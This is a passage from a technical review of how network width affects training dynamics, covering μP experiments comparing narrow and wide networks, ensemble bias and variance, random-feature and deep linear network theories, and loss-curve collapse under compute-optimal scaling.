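| Dataset | Network | Length of training | Sufficient width |
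|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M, 5 million small images | ResNet-18 | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | Transformer with 4 layers | One pass | About 4,000 |

The ImageNet runs repeated images but altered them heavily at random each time, so they were close to online training. On C4, a large collection of web text, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 2.5 billion tokens. The loss curves for different widths agreed early in training and separated later, but Vyas and colleagues did not say what width would be enough to prevent the separation.

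All three widths are within the range that practitioners use. GPT-3, from 2020, has a width of 12,288. The figures are rough because they come without a numerical tolerance, and each applies only to the length of training in its row. The factor of about 30 between the first and last rows does not measure the difficulty of the task alone, because N is the number of channels in one and the size of the residual stream in the other.

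Networks with the same average loss can still get different examples wrong, so Vyas and colleagues also compared individual predictions. For a held-out image or a hidden word, they tracked the logit of the correct answer, which is the network's raw score before it becomes a probability. They measured the root-mean-square difference from the widest network across many test points, and it shrank steadily as the networks widened. Setting the initial output of the ImageNet networks to zero barely changed the differences, which suggests that the random functions these networks computed before training were not the main source.

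The networks were also similar internally. Training on CIFAR-5M changed the distribution of the neurons' inputs from Gaussian to clearly non-Gaussian, with nearly the same shape at every large width. In a lazy network the distribution would have stayed close to the original Gaussian, so these networks were converging on a limit in which features change. Their feature kernels also converged, as did the transformers' attention matrices, which contain the weight from each position in a text to every other position.

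With a large learning rate and batches of 32 images, the loss fluctuated from step to step, and early in training even these fluctuations coincided across widths. The largest curvature of the loss rose to a plateau and stayed near it, as it does at the edge of stability.

This agreement depends on μP. When Vyas and colleagues trained the Wikitext transformers in the standard parameterization with one learning rate for all widths, that rate was too large for the widest networks, which barely learned. Among the others, wider networks did not consistently perform better.

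To check that the widest network approximated an infinitely wide one well, Vyas and colleagues also compared each width with the next, and these differences also shrank. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) compares finite networks, from width 64 to 65,536, directly with their infinite-width limits. After 2, 5 and 10 steps, μP networks were closer to their limit than networks in the standard or NTK parameterizations were to theirs. This supports the 2023 result for the start of training, but ten steps are too few to show any separation late in training.

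### Narrower networks separate first

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss curves for networks of different widths start together and then gradually separate, with the narrowest network falling behind first, then the next narrowest. Widening a network extends the period in which its loss matches that of still wider ones, so the width needed for a task depends on how long training lasts.

On CIFAR-5M, the learning curves of networks of width 128 and above stayed close together for the whole pass through the data. This may be because the task is easy or because the run ended before the curves had time to separate, and a single pass is not enough to tell which.

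Vyas and colleagues studied what happens when the width grows "with the training time *held fixed*", and found that sufficiently wide networks agree. They made no claim about limits in which width and training time grow together. But developers usually train larger models for longer, and the extra steps could undo the agreement that the extra width provides. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 examined this possibility directly.

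### Averaging narrow networks

To find out why the curves separate, Vyas and colleagues split the gap into variance and bias by averaging the logits of ensembles of networks. They measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The exact formulas for squared loss do not apply to cross-entropy, but a similar decomposition does. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that averaging logits lowers the loss by exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's predictions and those of its members. This divergence is zero if the members agree and positive otherwise, so the reduction in loss still measures disagreement.

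At large widths, averaging the networks' outputs made little difference because the outputs were already similar. At small widths it helped, but the bias was much larger than the variance, and a single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. The bias was also larger on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 than on CIFAR-5M. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, most of the gap between narrow and wide networks also remained after averaging.

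The ensembles were small, with four networks per width on Wikitext-103, but the losses at two ensemble sizes are enough to estimate whether larger ensembles would have closed the gap. If an ensemble of E networks has loss B + V/E, those two losses determine V and B, where B is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. Suppose a single narrow network has a loss of 2.50, four averaged ones have 2.44, and a very wide network has 2.30 (author's calculation). Then V is 0.08 and B is 2.42. Averaging more narrow networks would lower the loss by at most another 0.02, leaving a bias of 0.12 relative to the wide network. In the ImageNet experiments, ensembles of three, four and five networks had nearly identical losses, so V was small and more networks would have made little difference.

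The result fits poorly with the whitened-data theory described earlier, which predicts that variance dominates when there are many examples or input dimensions. Real data have eigenmodes of very different strengths, and the leading explanation of the bias involves the weak ones. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) found that larger models keep learning from these weak eigenmodes after smaller models have stalled.

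### How the loss depends on width

Vyas and colleagues next fitted the training loss at each width with the formula

L(N) = C N^(−β) + D

using the loss after two passes through ImageNet and one pass through Wikitext-103. D is the estimated loss at infinite width, and β determines how quickly networks approach it. The formula fitted both datasets very well, with an R² above 0.99. The exponent β differed between the two tasks and was well away from 1 in both.

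The coefficients of a 1/N expansion can depend on the task, the architecture and the training time, but the powers of N cannot. If the first term dominates, β must be 1 for every task. Vyas and colleagues therefore concluded that perturbation theory around the infinite-width limit describes these networks poorly late in training.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the sum of the first two terms of an expansion can resemble a different power law over a limited range of widths. For example, if the excess loss is proportional to (1/N)(1 − 20/N), the apparent exponent is 0.55 at N = 64 but 0.96 at N = 512 (author's calculation). A true power law would have the same exponent at both widths, so measuring over a wider range would tell them apart.

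Second, the estimate of β depends on the estimate of D, as Geiger and colleagues warned for their own fits. Suppose the true loss is 2 + 64/N, so β is exactly 1, and we measure it at widths from 64 to 512. If we take D to be 1.9 instead of 2, the apparent exponent falls to 0.76 (author's calculation). A high R² does not rule out such errors, because the formula has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only a few widths. The conclusion that the first term of the expansion is inadequate is fairly secure, but the stronger conclusion that β is a fixed property of each task is less so.

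The exponent also affects how well the widest network approximates an infinite one. If the excess loss follows a power law, each doubling of width reduces it by the same factor, and the excess remaining after the last doubling equals the last improvement divided by 2^β − 1. With β = 1, the remaining excess equals the last improvement. With β = 0.5 it is 2.4 times as large, and with β = 0.25 it is 5.3 times as large (author's calculation). Slow convergence therefore makes the measured biases too small. A positive β implies that a limit exists, but shrinking differences between successive widths do not. If the tenth doubling changed an output by 1/10, the eleventh by 1/11 and so on, the changes would keep shrinking while their sum grew without bound.

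Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, fitted the losses of four families of open language models against their width and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the finite-width expansion predicts. But they attribute this exponent to superposition, in which a model represents many more tokens and concepts than it has dimensions, so their vectors must overlap. In N dimensions, the squared overlap between two such vectors is typically about 1/N, and the resulting interference adds a loss of the same order. This explanation does not require the network to be close to its infinite-width limit. The models in each family also differ in depth, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width as the 2023 experiments did.

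Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured separate exponents for the part of the loss that ensembling removes and the part that it leaves. In their own family of transformers, which predict text one character at a time, the removable part scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.082, and the rest to the power −0.170. With a hundred times as many parameters, the removable part falls by 31 percent and the rest by 54 percent (author's calculation). If the extra parameters came from width alone, the network would be ten times wider, and the 1/N rule would predict a 90 percent reduction in variance.

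The two exponents suggest that the balance found in 2023 may shift with scale. In all the families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, the part that ensembling removes shrank more slowly than the rest, so ensembles became more competitive with single large models as size increased. This is only indirect evidence about the rule, since models in a family usually differ in more than width. The part that ensembling leaves also includes more than finite-width bias, because it contains everything that even an infinitely wide network would get wrong after the same training.

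### Training on repeated data

To study repeated data, Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over a random subset of 200,000 images from CIFAR-5M. On the training images, the losses of different widths did not converge, even for the widest networks they tried, and neither the bias nor the variance went to zero. On test images, both the bias and the variance shrank toward zero as the networks widened. The networks had memorized the training set to different degrees, but this barely affected their performance on new images.

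Part of the disagreement in training loss probably comes from how Vyas and colleagues measured it. The losses were close to zero, so they compared them on a logarithmic scale, which shows ratios. Ratios can keep growing while the errors themselves vanish, as in the earlier single-mode example. Training losses of 0.0001 and 0.0003 are far apart on such a plot, although the difference has no practical importance by itself.

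The same separation appeared when Vyas and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs without taking steps to keep the data fresh. The loss curves for different widths agreed at first, then diverged sharply after about five passes through the data, when the networks began to overfit.

Wrong labels also changed the results on test images. Vyas and colleagues used 50,000 images with noise in half of the labels. Test performance got worse during training and later recovered, a pattern called double descent. Single networks of different widths now differed considerably, and the variance was much larger than with clean labels. Surprisingly, some ensembles of narrower networks did better than ensembles of wider ones.

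Vyas and colleagues had always found wider networks to be better in online training, and they suggested that exceptions for ensembles can occur only when data repeat. One possible reason for these exceptions, which they did not test, is that wider networks fit wrong labels sooner and so have memorized more of them at a given step. Averaging removes errors that differ between networks, but not an error that every network has learned from the same wrong label.

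Language models trained on repeated text have since given the clearest cases of ensembles beating larger models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, tuning the weight decay for each size to stop the larger ones from overfitting. The best weight decay was up to about 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily with size, toward an estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

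Ensembles of models with 300 million parameters had a lower estimated limit, 3.34, and an ensemble of only three was below the single-model limit of 3.43. Retuning the members for use in an ensemble lowered the limit to 3.27. The best members were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay, so each overfitted more than the best single model. The limits are extrapolations, but repeating the fit with different random seeds changed the single-model limit by at most 0.02, much less than the 0.09 difference between 3.43 and 3.34.

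If variance were the only disadvantage of a smaller model, an infinite ensemble could match an infinitely large model but not beat it, so something else must favor the ensembles. Kim and colleagues suggest that a single network tends to rely on only some of the useful features in its data, and that separately trained networks learn different ones. Unlike in the 2023 test, they scaled the number of parameters instead of width alone, and the members of each ensemble saw the data in different orders. Changing only the order, with the same initialization, gave most of the benefit. An infinitely wide network would still depend on the order of its batches, so some of the variance that averaging removed here did not come from finite width.

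In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) compared transformers of different sizes, which is closer to the question of width. They trained the models repeatedly on fixed subsets of FineWeb, a collection of web text. On subsets of 10 to 100 million tokens, the loss on held-out text reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum after fewer passes, which fits the idea that they memorize sooner.

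Doubling the width of a network roughly quadruples its parameters, so training four networks takes about as much compute as training one that is twice as wide. With 100 million tokens of data, the four averaged networks had a loss 0.16 lower than the wider network's, so they assigned about 17 percent more probability to the correct token, on a geometric average (author's calculation). Averaging also reduced the late rise in the loss and moved the best stopping point later.

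The benefit of averaging thus depends on whether the networks train on fresh data. In the 2023 online runs, the narrow networks had most of their excess error in common, so using a wider network worked better than averaging narrow ones. When models repeat a small dataset, they overfit it in partly different ways, and averaging several narrower models can help more than extra width.

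## Models that explain the late gap, 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 online experiments, the gap between narrow and wide networks grew during training, and averaging the outputs of narrow networks closed only a small part of it. Theorists have since reproduced both effects in models simple enough to solve, mostly networks with fixed features and deep linear networks. In the fixed-feature models, a narrow network has too few features to capture the weaker patterns in the data. This hardly matters at first, when every network is learning the strong patterns, but the weaker patterns account for most of the loss that remains late in training.

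### Slow modes in a narrow network

Vyas and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in lazy networks, where the kernel's eigenmodes determine the whole loss curve. They trained depth-3 networks online to fit a quadratic polynomial of five-dimensional inputs. They predicted each ensemble's loss from the tangent kernel averaged over initializations, ignoring any correlation between a network's kernel and its error. The predictions matched the ensembles' losses, and ensembles of wider networks still did better than ensembles of narrower ones. The bias in these networks therefore comes from the averaged kernel.

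With that kernel, the loss is

L(t) = Σₖ cₖ² e^(−2λₖt)

where λₖ is the eigenvalue of mode k and cₖ² is the share of the target in that mode. Narrowness could in principle change either. The eigenvalues turned out to be almost the same at every width, but the eigenfunctions were different, and the narrower networks had more of the target in modes with small eigenvalues.

Suppose there are two modes, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and that the slow mode contains 1 percent of the target in a wide network and 5 percent in a narrow one (author's calculation). At t = 0.1 their losses differ by less than 1 percent. By t = 1 the narrow network's loss is 24 percent higher, and by t = 10 it is five times as high. Averaging many narrow networks would not reduce this gap, because the misalignment is in their average kernel.

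Vyas and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResNet-18 networks that had finished training on CIFAR-5M. They averaged the final kernels at each width and calculated how quickly training with that fixed kernel would fit the labels. The calculated fit was slightly faster for the wider networks' kernels. Again, width hardly affected the eigenvalues but did affect the kernels' alignment with the target. This calculation describes a hypothetical second training run, so it is only indirect evidence about the run that produced the kernels. Strong feature learning could reduce the effect in the small networks.

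These measurements locate the bias, but predicting its size at a given width requires a model of how a narrow network's features differ from those of an infinitely wide one.

### A network with N random features

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, built such a model from the eigenmodes ψₖ of the infinite-width kernel. Mode k varies over the data with variance λₖ, and the target is a weighted sum of all the modes, y(x) = Σₖ w\*ₖ ψₖ(x). The narrow network has only N features, each of them a random mixture of every mode:

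f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ wⱼ Σₖ Aⱼₖ ψₖ(x)

The mixing coefficients Aⱼₖ are independent Gaussian numbers drawn at initialization, and training changes only the weights wⱼ. We can think of N as the width of a network with one hidden layer and fixed incoming weights. Bordelon and colleagues chose Gaussian mixing because it makes the model solvable and gives the right kernel as N goes to infinity. In a real network, nobody knows in general how the finite-width features mix the infinite-width ones.

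Let vₖ be the part of w\*ₖ that the network has not yet learned. If data are unlimited, gradient descent gives

dv/dt = −(1/N) AᵀA Λ v

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. At infinite width AᵀA/N is the identity matrix, so every mode decays at its own rate. At finite width the matrix has rank N, so training can move v in only N directions, and the error in all the other directions stays where it started. The loss therefore levels off above zero, however long training lasts.

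### The response function

To work out how each mode decays, Bordelon and colleagues used dynamical mean-field theory. Let Hₖ(t) be the fraction of w\*ₖ that remains unlearned at time t, averaged over the random mixtures. They solved for its Fourier transform. Write s for iω, where ω is the frequency; large s describes early training and small s describes late training. With unlimited data,

Hₖ(s) = 1 / (s + λₖR(s))

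R(s) = 1 − (1/N) Σₖ λₖR(s) / (s + λₖR(s))

The response function R measures how a small change to the training signal at one feature affects that signal later, after the other features have reacted. At infinite width, R is 1 and the first equation gives the usual decay e^(−λₖt). At finite width, R is below 1, which slows every mode as if its eigenvalue had shrunk. The second equation sums over all the modes, so each mode's progress depends on the others.

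We can estimate that sum by counting (author's calculation). A term is close to 1 if λₖ is well above s and close to 0 if λₖ is well below s. If we take s to be 1/t, the terms close to 1 belong to the modes that the network has learned by time t, so R is below 1 by roughly the number of learned modes divided by N. A network with 1,000 features is about 1 percent slower than an infinitely wide one when it has learned 10 modes, and it stops learning as the number of learned modes approaches 1,000.

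For early training, expanding R at large s gives

Hₖ(t) ≈ e^(−λₖt) + (c/(Nλₖ)) [1 − (1 + λₖt) e^(−λₖt)]

where c is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The correction is of order 1/N for every task, as in the earlier expansions. It is also positive, so in this model narrowness can only slow learning down. While λₖt is small, the correction is about cλₖt²/(2N), which grows as the square of the training time (author's calculation).

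Late in training, R shrinks in proportion to s. Writing R = rs, the unlearned fraction of mode k settles at 1/(1 + λₖr), and the second equation becomes

N = Σₖ λₖr / (1 + λₖr)

About N modes have λₖr above 1, so the network learns most of its N strongest modes and little of the weaker ones. The late loss depends on how much of the target is in the weaker modes, so it varies by task, unlike the early correction.

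### The time of departure

The eigenvalues of kernels on real data often fall roughly as a power law. Bordelon and colleagues assume that the eigenvalue λₖ is proportional to k^(−b) and that the target's variance in mode k is proportional to k^(−a). A larger b means that weak modes take longer to learn, and a larger a means that more of the target's variance is in strong modes.

Mode k takes a time of order k^b to learn, so an infinitely wide network has learned about t^(1/b) modes by time t. Each unlearned mode k contributes k^(−a) to the loss, and summing these contributions gives a loss that scales as t^(−(a−1)/b). A network with N features can learn only about N modes, so the same sum gives a loss floor that scales as N^(−(a−1)).

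The one exception is when a is greater than 2b + 1. Even for strong modes, a fraction of about (k/N)^b of mode k's weight remains unlearned. For the first mode this leaves a loss of order N^(−2b), which dominates in this case. The general floor is therefore N^(−min(a−1, 2b)), although Bordelon and colleagues note that natural data are rarely easy enough for the exponent 2b to apply.

The infinite network's loss reaches the narrow network's floor when t is about N^b, and this is when the narrow network departs. Take a = 1.5 and b = 1.5, so that the infinite network's loss falls as t^(−1/3) and the floor as N^(−1/2). With N = 100 the floor is 0.1, which the network reaches near t = 1,000. With N = 400 it is 0.05, reached near t = 8,000. The table leaves out constants and uses whichever of the two terms is larger (author's calculation):

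| Training time t | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 1,600 | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 64,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Real curves bend gradually instead of stopping short, but they separate in this order, starting with the narrowest network. The late exponent is 0.5 here but depends on the task, as do the exponents that Vyas and colleagues measured on ImageNet and Wikitext-103. In simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, Bordelon and colleagues confirmed that the gap shrinks as 1/N early in training and that the final loss falls as N^(−0.5).

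The model also implies a much milder width requirement than the worst-case bounds. A network needs about t^(1/b) features to follow the limit up to time t. With b = 1.5, doubling the training time requires 1.6 times as many features (author's calculation), whereas the polynomial guarantee for two-layer networks requires 64 times the width.

If the computation per step is proportional to N, reaching a given loss takes the least computation when t increases in proportion to N^b, so each network trains until about the time it diverges from wider networks. In the example, with 32 times as much computation, the network should have four times as many features and train for eight times as many steps.

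### When data are also limited

A finite training set enters the model almost as a finite width does. It adds a second response function, with the number of examples P in place of N, and a second loss floor of P^(−min(a−1, 2b)). Once N is well above P, extra features speed up training but hardly lower the final test loss. The gap between training and test loss starts at order 1/P and grows as the network reuses the same examples. Online training has no floor set by P, although small batches add noise to the loss without stopping learning.

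*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) examines the slowdown caused by limited data more closely. The network has the same features as the target, so its width does not limit it. Training on P examples still couples each mode to its own past errors, which slows learning. Without weight decay, the memory function that describes this coupling satisfies the same equation as R, with P in place of N (author's calculation). The average error in each mode shrinks during training while the fluctuations around it grow, so the test loss can reach a minimum and then rise. The equations for too few examples and too few features are similar enough that a loss curve alone may not show which one is limiting a network.

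### Why widening helps more than averaging

For random-feature networks trained on unlimited data, the bias that remains after averaging is

Σₖ λₖ (w\*ₖ)² Hₖ(t)²

Adding networks does not change Hₖ, the average fraction that each of them leaves unlearned. Only more features can do that.

An example with two modes, a strong one with variance 1 and a weak one with variance 0.01, shows the difference (author's calculation). Each of two networks has a single feature, which is the sum of the modes in one network and their difference in the other. If the target is the strong mode, each network can fit it with a loss of 0.0099. Their errors are mostly unwanted contributions from the weak mode, with opposite signs, so averaging the two outputs cuts the loss to 0.0001. If the target is the weak mode, each network again has a loss of 0.0099, but it learns only 1 percent of the target because using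 its feature more heavily would bring in too much of the strong mode. Averaging then lowers the loss only to 0.0098, because both networks miss the same 99 percent of the target.

For power-law data with a − 1 less than b, variance makes up a fraction (a − 1)/b of the floor and bias makes up the rest (author's calculation). With a = b = 1.5, variance is a third of the floor, so averaging an infinitely large ensemble would lower the floor by a third. A single network could match that with 2.25 times as many features. On an equal budget, averaging two networks lowers the floor by 17 percent, while doubling the features of one network lowers it by 29 percent.

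On real images the variance share may be even smaller. Bordelon and colleagues measured the initial tangent kernels of ResNets on CIFAR-5M, for telling animate from inanimate objects, and found b of about 2.0 and a of about 1.15. With these values, the formula gives a variance share of 7.5 percent (author's calculation). This fits the 2023 finding that bias was much larger than variance in narrow networks, and larger on harder tasks.

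Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, studied fully trained random-feature models in which a fixed total number of features is divided among K networks. They proved that when the ridge penalty, a form of weight decay, is tuned separately for each K, the test loss always rises with K, so one large network is best. The proof relies on large-system formulas for the loss and treats the random features as Gaussian. An ensemble reduces variance, but a larger network reduces it faster when the penalty is adjusted to hold the bias constant.

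How much the loss rises when one large network is split into an ensemble depends on the data. If every member has far more features than there are examples, the loss depends mainly on the total number of features, and the ensemble does nearly as well as the single network. If the members have too few features, splitting can raise the loss a lot. For 10,000 features and a = 1.5, the floor is about 0.01 for a single network but about 0.1 for a hundred networks with 100 features each (author's calculation, constants left out). In the units used here, Ruben and colleagues' measurements for ReLU features give a − 1 of about 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.41 on handwritten digits, both well below b. For such tasks, the bias determines how fast the loss falls as the budget grows.

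They also found that ensembles stayed close to the best performance over a wider range of penalties, so an ensemble can be the safer choice when careful tuning is impossible.

The theorem implies that no ensemble of random-feature models can beat the infinite-width kernel model with a well-chosen penalty. The language-model ensembles of 2025, however, had a lower estimated limiting loss than a single infinitely large model, even after tuning. Ruben and colleagues attribute such exceptions in deep networks to feature learning, since lazy networks behave like the random-feature models in their theorem. But the theorem also assumes that an ensemble's members differ only in their random features, and the language models were also trained on their data in different orders.

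### Deep linear networks

Random-feature models have only one trained layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, solved a model in which every layer is trained. Its neurons output weighted sums without applying a nonlinear function, so the network can represent only linear functions of its input. Its training is still nonlinear because the layers' weights are multiplied together, and in μP its features change substantially.

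They studied the proportional limit, in which the width N, the input dimension d and the number of examples P go to infinity with their ratios fixed. The effects of order P/N that made the earlier 1/N expansion fail therefore stay finite, and the theory includes them. In a linear network, sums over examples and sums over neurons can change places, so the large kernel tables of the earlier DMFT reduce to averages that depend only on two times. For 50,000 images and 1,000 steps, each table shrinks from 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries to a million (author's calculation).

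The test loss splits into parts:

L(t) = bias + (d/(Nγ²)) V_width + (d/P) V_data + label noise

V_width, the limited-width variance, comes from the random initial weights, and V_data, the limited-data variance, comes from the random training set. Each is a sum over all pairs of earlier training steps. Averaging the outputs of many networks, each trained on a different dataset from a different initialization, would remove both.

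Averaging networks would not remove the bias, which also depends on N/d and P/d. Finite width adds a feedback term of strength proportional to d/N to the signals entering the first hidden layer, and the effect spreads through the other layers. This slows learning even for the averaged network. As in the random-feature model, a narrow network therefore follows a different average path through training, with more noise around that path. Unlike in that model, the network here learns its features, so the bias does not depend on freezing them.

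The theory reproduces the earlier finding that wider networks learn faster in μP but can learn more slowly in the NTK parameterization. It also explains why the best learning rate hardly changes with width in μP but rises with width in the NTK parameterization, where widening makes training lazier. Residual networks also approach a limit as depth increases, provided each layer's contribution shrinks as one over the square root of the depth.

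### How feature learning changes the exponents

Bordelon and Pehlevan also applied an approximate version of the theory to power-law data, where it became accurate at widths and batch sizes of about 16. Let β = (a − 1)/b, the exponent with which an infinitely wide lazy network's loss falls over time. In an infinitely wide rich network, the exponent is

2β/(1 + β) if β < 1, and β otherwise

Feature learning therefore increases the power-law exponent on hard tasks and leaves it unchanged on easy ones. The same authors, with Atanasov, derived the hard-task exponent in 2024 for networks with one hidden layer, and the 2025 theory gives it at any depth. In the running example β is 1/3, so the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If constants are ignored, the rich network reaches a loss of 0.1 at t = 100 instead of t = 1,000 (author's calculation).

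Narrow rich networks eventually depart from this curve too, but in the simulations on power-law data they kept learning, only more slowly. A random-feature network stops improving because its features can't represent the rest of the target. A linear network of any width can represent a linear target exactly, so it has no such floor. Narrow width can thus delay a network that learns features without permanently limiting it, at least when the target is simple enough for the network to represent.

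### Learning first, overfitting later

The gap can also grow because a network begins to fit noise. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied nonlinear networks with one hidden layer that train repeatedly on the same noisy examples. The target depends on one hidden direction in the data. They let the input dimension d and the number of examples P go to infinity together, and then made the network wide while holding P/(Nd) fixed. Starting from mean-field initialization, with small output weights, training passes through three stages:

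| Time | Training loss | Test loss | Total size of output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Falls | Falls with it | Order 1 |
| Between 1 and N | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Growing, but well below √N |
| Order N and later | Falls to zero | Rises | Order √N |

In the first stage the network finds the hidden direction without overfitting, but in the last stage it fits the noise and loses what it had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. Its test loss rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data. The two stages are far apart in time because fitting the noise requires large output weights, which take time of order N to grow.

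Larger networks therefore overfit later in this limit, but they also train on more data, because the number of examples grows with the width. At d = 100 and P/(Nd) = 0.3, a network of width 100 trains on 3,000 examples and starts to overfit near t = 100, while one of width 1,000 trains on 30,000 and starts near t = 1,000 (author's calculation, constants left out). In the 2023 experiments, all the networks trained on the same images, so the theory does not directly explain why those curves separated.

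Montanari and Urbani's calculation shows that the gap between training and test loss can stay small until the training time becomes comparable to N, even when a network repeats its data. The network leaves the mean-field regime much earlier, after the first of three stages, because its output weights grow beyond the mean-field scale in the second. The calculation replaces each example's fitting error, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Montanari and Urbani found that the results describe actual networks well, and they proved two simple results that support the same picture, but there is no rigorous proof of all three stages.

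### What fixed features and linear networks leave out

Bordelon and colleagues tested the random-feature model on linearized ResNets, the kind of network it describes. Using exponents measured on CIFAR-5M, they predicted that the loss would fall as compute to the power −0.05 when the networks were trained optimally for each amount of compute. The linearized networks closely matched this prediction. Ordinary ResNets, which learn features, improved substantially faster.

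Bordelon and colleagues tried to correct the prediction by replacing the initial kernel with the one from the end of training, using ResNets of width 128 trained for 64 passes through the data. Training had changed the kernel substantially. Its eigenvalues decayed more slowly, with b falling from 2.0 to about 1.4, and its top mode captured more and more of the task. But the loss predicted from the final kernel still fell more slowly than the actual loss. The kernel kept changing throughout training, so no single snapshot of it could account for the whole curve.

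The deep linear theory follows changing features, but only for linear functions, and it requires a lot of computation for very deep networks and long runs. Montanari and Urbani include nonlinear neurons and feature learning, but only for one hidden layer and a target with a single hidden direction. All of these models use squared loss. None combines depth, nonlinear neurons and realistic data, the setting in which Vyas and colleagues measured the gap.

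This matters most for predicting when a particular network will depart, because the random-feature estimate of that time, N^b, is very sensitive to the spectral exponent b. For N = 128, the initial kernel's exponent of 2.0 gives a departure time of about 16,000, and the final kernel's 1.4 gives about 900 (author's calculation, constants left out). Feature learning may change the form of the rule as well as its exponent.

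## Letting width and training time grow together, 2025 to 2026

Comparing narrow and wide networks after the same number of steps isolates the effect of width, but developers usually train larger models on more data. For language models, a common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. Doubling a transformer's width at fixed depth roughly quadruples its parameters, so under this rule it also roughly quadruples the data and multiplies the training computation by about 16 (author's calculation).

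A limit that fixes the number of training steps cannot describe a sequence of models in which width and training time grow together. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) calls that limit "overly optimistic" about performance when the dataset is large relative to the model.

We can instead compare models at the same fraction of their own training runs, matching a narrow network halfway through a short run with a wide one halfway through a long run.

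### Loss curves on a common scale

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for three families of networks, all in μP. Two were transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters and widths from 768 to 2,048. One predicted the next pixel in greyscale CIFAR-5M images, and the other predicted the next character in records of chess games. The third family was seven-layer fully connected networks (MLPs) that learned a synthetic function, a sum of waves with power-law frequencies.

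To decide how long to train each model, Qiu and colleagues first trained every size at a constant learning rate, averaged five runs, and found which size had the lowest loss for each amount of computation. They then fitted a power law to these results. For a model with p parameters, the compute-optimal number of training tokens, t\*, was proportional to p^γ. For chess, γ was 1.02, so t\* grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

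They then rescaled each loss curve to

ℓ(x) = (L(xt\*) − L₀) / (L(t\*) − L₀)

where x is the fraction of training completed. L₀ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of what would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The normalized loss ℓ always ends at 1, and a value of 1.5 means that the reducible part of the loss is still 50 percent above its final value.

After this rescaling, the curves for different sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse. They measured it with the collapse deviation, the standard deviation of ℓ(x) across model sizes and random seeds, divided by its mean. They compared this with a noise floor, the relative spread in reducible loss between repeated runs of one size.

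At a constant learning rate, the collapse deviation was about equal to the noise floor. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the deviation fell below the noise floor for much of training, in some cases the whole second half. During that time, the normalized curves of models of different sizes agreed more closely than the unnormalized curves of repeated runs.

This is possible because ℓ divides each curve by that run's own final loss. If a run is 2 percent above average halfway through and also at the end, the division removes the difference. What remains is the noise that the run picks up between x and the end, and a decaying learning rate makes this small. Qiu and colleagues predicted that the deviation would be proportional to

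√(η(1 − τ))

where η is the current learning rate relative to its peak and τ is the fraction of the run's total learning rate already used. Their CIFAR-5M measurements followed this formula well. With 10 percent of training left, it gives a deviation ten times smaller for a linear decay to zero than for a constant rate (author's calculation). If they had divided by the average final loss instead, the deviation would have returned to the noise floor. The result therefore depends partly on the normalization, and it doesn't mean that the raw losses of different sizes are closer together than those of repeated runs.

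### Why the number of parameters cancels

Seed noise aside, the average curves must also have the same shape at every size. Suppose the loss is

L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

in units that absorb any constants. The exponent μ has nothing to do with μP. The second term is the cost of too little training and the third is the cost of too few parameters, much like the time-limited and width-limited losses of the random-feature models. This formula fitted the CIFAR-5M curves well at a constant learning rate but fitted the chess curves less well.

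Computation is roughly proportional to t times p. If we keep it fixed and increase p by 1 percent, t must fall by 1 percent. The training term then rises by μt^(−μ) percent of a unit, and the parameter term falls by νp^(−ν) percent of a unit. At the best division of computation, these changes cancel:

μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν)

With r = ν/μ, the training term at the end of the run is therefore rp^(−ν). At fraction x of the run it is larger by a factor of x^(−μ), so

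ℓ(x) = (rx^(−μ)p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) / (rp^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) = (rx^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and p has dropped out.

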